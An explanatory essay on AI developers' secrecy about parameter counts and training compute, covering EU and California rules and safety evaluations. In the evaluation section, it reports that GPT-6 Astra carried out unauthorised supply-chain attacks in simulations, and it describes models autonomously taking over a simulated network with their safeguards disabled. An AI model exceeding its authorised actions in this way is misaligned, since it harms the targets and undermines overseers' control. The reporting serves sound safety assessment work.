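Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, also scored zero on compute, and the two companies had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. IBM and the business-software company Writer got full marks on compute, which Wan and colleagues take as evidence that companies are largely free to choose how open they are. I agree, but IBM has less to lose by being open. IBM put the total cost of a model with 8 billion parameters at about $10 million, and few rivals would change their plans because of that figure. Wan and colleagues also observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the least open developers.

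### Would a parameter count help a rival?

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that both reasons were "self evident", according to a copy of the article on downes.ca. He said that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He considered safety the less pressing reason at that point, but expected it to become more important as models grew more powerful.

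The commercial argument for secrecy is much stronger for a full technical description than for a parameter count alone. A full description would give rivals free access to the results of experiments OpenAI paid for. A rival that learned GPT-4o's exact size would still not know what text OpenAI trained it on, for how long, or by what method. Those choices greatly affect performance. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has about an eighth of GPT-3's parameters but scores almost twice as high on MMLU.

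Still, knowing a model's size can save a company money if it learns the size in time. In 2025, a company deciding whether to pay for a much larger pre-training run could have saved hundreds of millions of dollars if it had known for certain whether GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5.

Google defends its secrecy on related grounds. It told the index's researchers that compute and parameter figures, combined with a description of the architecture and a summary of the data, could help competitors work out its approach, and that attackers might use them to reverse-engineer its models. The first concern has some merit, because anyone who knows both *C* and *N* can use the 6*ND* rule to estimate the number of training tokens. But it is an objection to publishing several exact figures together, and a company could address it by publishing a single rounded figure.

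The commercial value of keeping a model's size secret also fades over time. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and has still not published its size. The best remaining argument for secrecy is that rivals could use the sizes of several old models to estimate the size of the current one, but the estimate would not be very good because the trend seems to have been so irregular since GPT-4.

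### The spread of dangerous abilities

Sutskever argued on safety grounds that developers should not help others build powerful models, because such models would eventually make it easy to cause great harm. This is a strong reason to protect a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters), since anyone who has them can run the model without its safeguards, and a reasonable one for keeping some training methods secret. But a group that knows only the parameter count still needs the chips, data and skill to build the model.

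Experience since 2023 suggests secrecy about size does little to stop imitation. The leaked account of GPT-4 contained far more than a parameter count, yet the open models that later overtook GPT-4 were mostly much smaller, so their developers had not simply copied its design. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model with results close to o1's. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months earlier and had published neither o1's size nor the details of its training. Fuller disclosure might have made R1 possible sooner, but nobody can measure how much sooner.

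A better version of the safety argument for secrecy is that publishing compute figures could reveal how cheaply a dangerous model can be trained. Suppose that a model with dangerous hacking skills took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, when most people had assumed ten times as much. Many more governments and companies would learn from the published figure that they could afford to train one. This is a reason to give exact compute figures to regulators before the public, or to publish them after a delay, but not to withhold them from regulators.

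### Racing

The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's safety document for that release, also describes a concern it calls acceleration risk. If a new model makes competitors hurry, safety standards may fall and dangerous systems may arrive sooner. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce it, as would publicising the model less than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety work and launched GPT-4 without the extra delay.

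History gives some support to the concern that publishing a model's size encourages competitors to build larger ones. Within two years of OpenAI publishing GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters, other companies announced models with 178 billion (AI21 Labs), 530 billion (Microsoft and Nvidia), 280 billion (DeepMind) and 540 billion (Google). Research on scaling laws also gave these companies a reason to build large models, but a published record gives competitors an obvious figure to beat.

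Published figures also helped end that contest. In 2022 DeepMind compared the sizes and token counts of several of these models and concluded that developers were making them too large for the amount of text they were trained on. It then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on more text, and Chinchilla beat DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model for the same compute. The mistake would have been harder to see if every company had kept its figures secret.

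OpenAI's current practice does not fit the racing argument well either. The company announced how many GPUs it used for GPT-6 Astra, which gave competitors a target to beat but was not enough information for researchers to calculate the compute.

### What outsiders could do with the figures

Outsiders could use published compute figures to check a company's promises. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models for dangerous abilities each time effective compute more than doubled during training. Estimates from hardware put GPT-4.5 at between 5 and 23 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.3 to 4.5 doublings, before counting any gain from better methods. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the promise required two rounds of tests or at least four.

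The figures would also help people prepare for the next model. If a developer discloses plans for a training run with ten times the compute, testers can build harder tests in advance, and network security companies can start work sooner. Even a rough forecast could be useful when a new test takes months to build.

Perhaps the most important use of disclosed scale is to distinguish a new method from a larger training run. Suppose a model improves as much as it would from a tenfold increase in compute. If the whole gain came from more chips, a rival with a tenth of the hardware would need about two years to catch up at an efficiency gain of 3× a year, or one year at 10×. If it came from a new training method, the rival could catch up as soon as it learned the method. Export controls on AI chips can slow the spread of progress that depends on more chips, but they have much less effect on the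 spread of new methods. Outsiders can only estimate which of the two produced GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5.

Undisclosed scale limits research on safety as it does research on reasoning. If a team finds that GPT-5 deceives its users less than GPT-4 did, it cannot test whether size made the difference. It can repeat the experiment on open models of known size, but these may differ from OpenAI's in many other ways. Parameter counts alone would not make such work reproducible. In the 2025 index, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests.

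### Measuring danger directly

Evaluators can test whether a model is dangerous without knowing its size. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology.

The institute's December 2026 results are the clearest example. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in, and the models did original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

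The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary customer could achieve with them against a company defending its network. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Knowing the models' parameter counts would not have strengthened that conclusion.

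Other testers found a similar jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Tests can also measure what a model tends to do. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software or services that the real target depends on.

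Testers can forecast without compute figures by extending the trend in their own results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI does this with time horizons for hacking tasks. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the revised projection too. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so the revision roughly doubled the one-year forecast.

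Tests have limits that a compute figure does not. A tester needs a finished or nearly finished model, and the institute published its network results more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's release. The tester also needs the developer's cooperation to switch off safeguards. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it is safe, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt or more thinking time. Testing one company's model also gives little indication of how soon others could build an equally capable one.

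The case for using tests to decide whether to release a particular model is much stronger than the case for using compute figures. Compute figures matter more for decisions made before there is a model to test. Even then, they probably would not have predicted that GPT-6 Astra would succeed in every completed run where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

### Compute thresholds and their critics

Regulators use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Outside estimates don't establish whether some of OpenAI's models exceed these thresholds.

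| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, if the leak is right | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores; 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ from hardware | Yes | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 6.5 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably not |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation | Probably not | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

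The table also illustrates the main objection to thresholds. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but less likely to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold. The open model gpt-oss-120b beats GPT-4's published MMLU score but probably falls below both thresholds. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail.

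Reasoning models have strengthened this objection, since GPT-5.2 solved far more logic puzzles at high reasoning effort with no change in its training compute. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ two years later and can fall outside the presumption.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends using training compute, but only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, so officials would then use tests, not compute, to decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits the first step because it is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training begins. Test scores are available only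 later, and they depend on the tester's skill and on whether the model cheats.

This answers much of Hooker's criticism, provided that regulators keep the threshold up to date and can also regulate dangerous models below it. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold and to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its parameter count, test results or number of users. A company can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

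### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of knowing that it will. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, count the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data as well as for pre-training. Under that reading, OpenAI would have to count some of the computation that a larger model used to write training data for a smaller one.

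The company must also keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters and the computational resources used in training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it. Other companies that build products on the model receive shorter documentation, and the public gets only a summary of the training content.

| Information | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
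|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Exact to two significant figures, on request | A range | Nothing required |
| Training compute | Notice above 10²⁵ FLOP; details on request | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Training data | Type, origin and size, on request | Type and origin | Summary with broad size bands |

The entries for parameters follow the form in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Act lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the information for companies that build on a model, but the form lets the developer give those companies a range. OpenAI has signed the code in full, according to Wan and colleagues. The code encourages developers to consider publishing more of their documentation.

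Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a figure given to the AI Office does not become public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a listing would show at most that a model's compute was above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would not show that if the Commission had designated the model on other grounds.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to obtain the figures that outside researchers have to estimate, and to check them against hardware records.

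### California and the revoked federal rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require any developer to publish a parameter count or a compute total, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

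The public therefore learns more about a company's safety procedures from California's law, while European officials can learn more about the model. Neither arrangement lets an independent researcher check whether the compute figure is right. If OpenAI describes a model as covered by SB 53, readers can infer that training it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This would add nothing for GPT-6 Astra, since its training compute is 2.6 times that threshold even in the lowest scenario.

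The federal government also briefly had a reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and give the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. If the leak is right, GPT-4 would have fallen well below the 10²⁶ threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the first GPT model that might have crossed that threshold. Even under the order, the reports would have gone to the government, not to the public.

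### What has become public

By early December 2026, none of these rules had led anyone to publish a parameter count or compute total for any of OpenAI's flagship GPT models. Wan and colleagues had expected the AI Act to make companies more open about their training data, and it has, slightly. But the open-ended size band in OpenAI's summaries would probably still not earn the index's point for data size, which requires precision to one significant figure. The number of GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra is more informative, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

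The AI Office may already have exact figures for GPT-5 and its successors, since OpenAI released those models after the duties took effect. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. If OpenAI still offers GPT-4 in Europe then, it will have to document the model's size and training compute for the AI Office, which must keep any trade secrets among those figures confidential.
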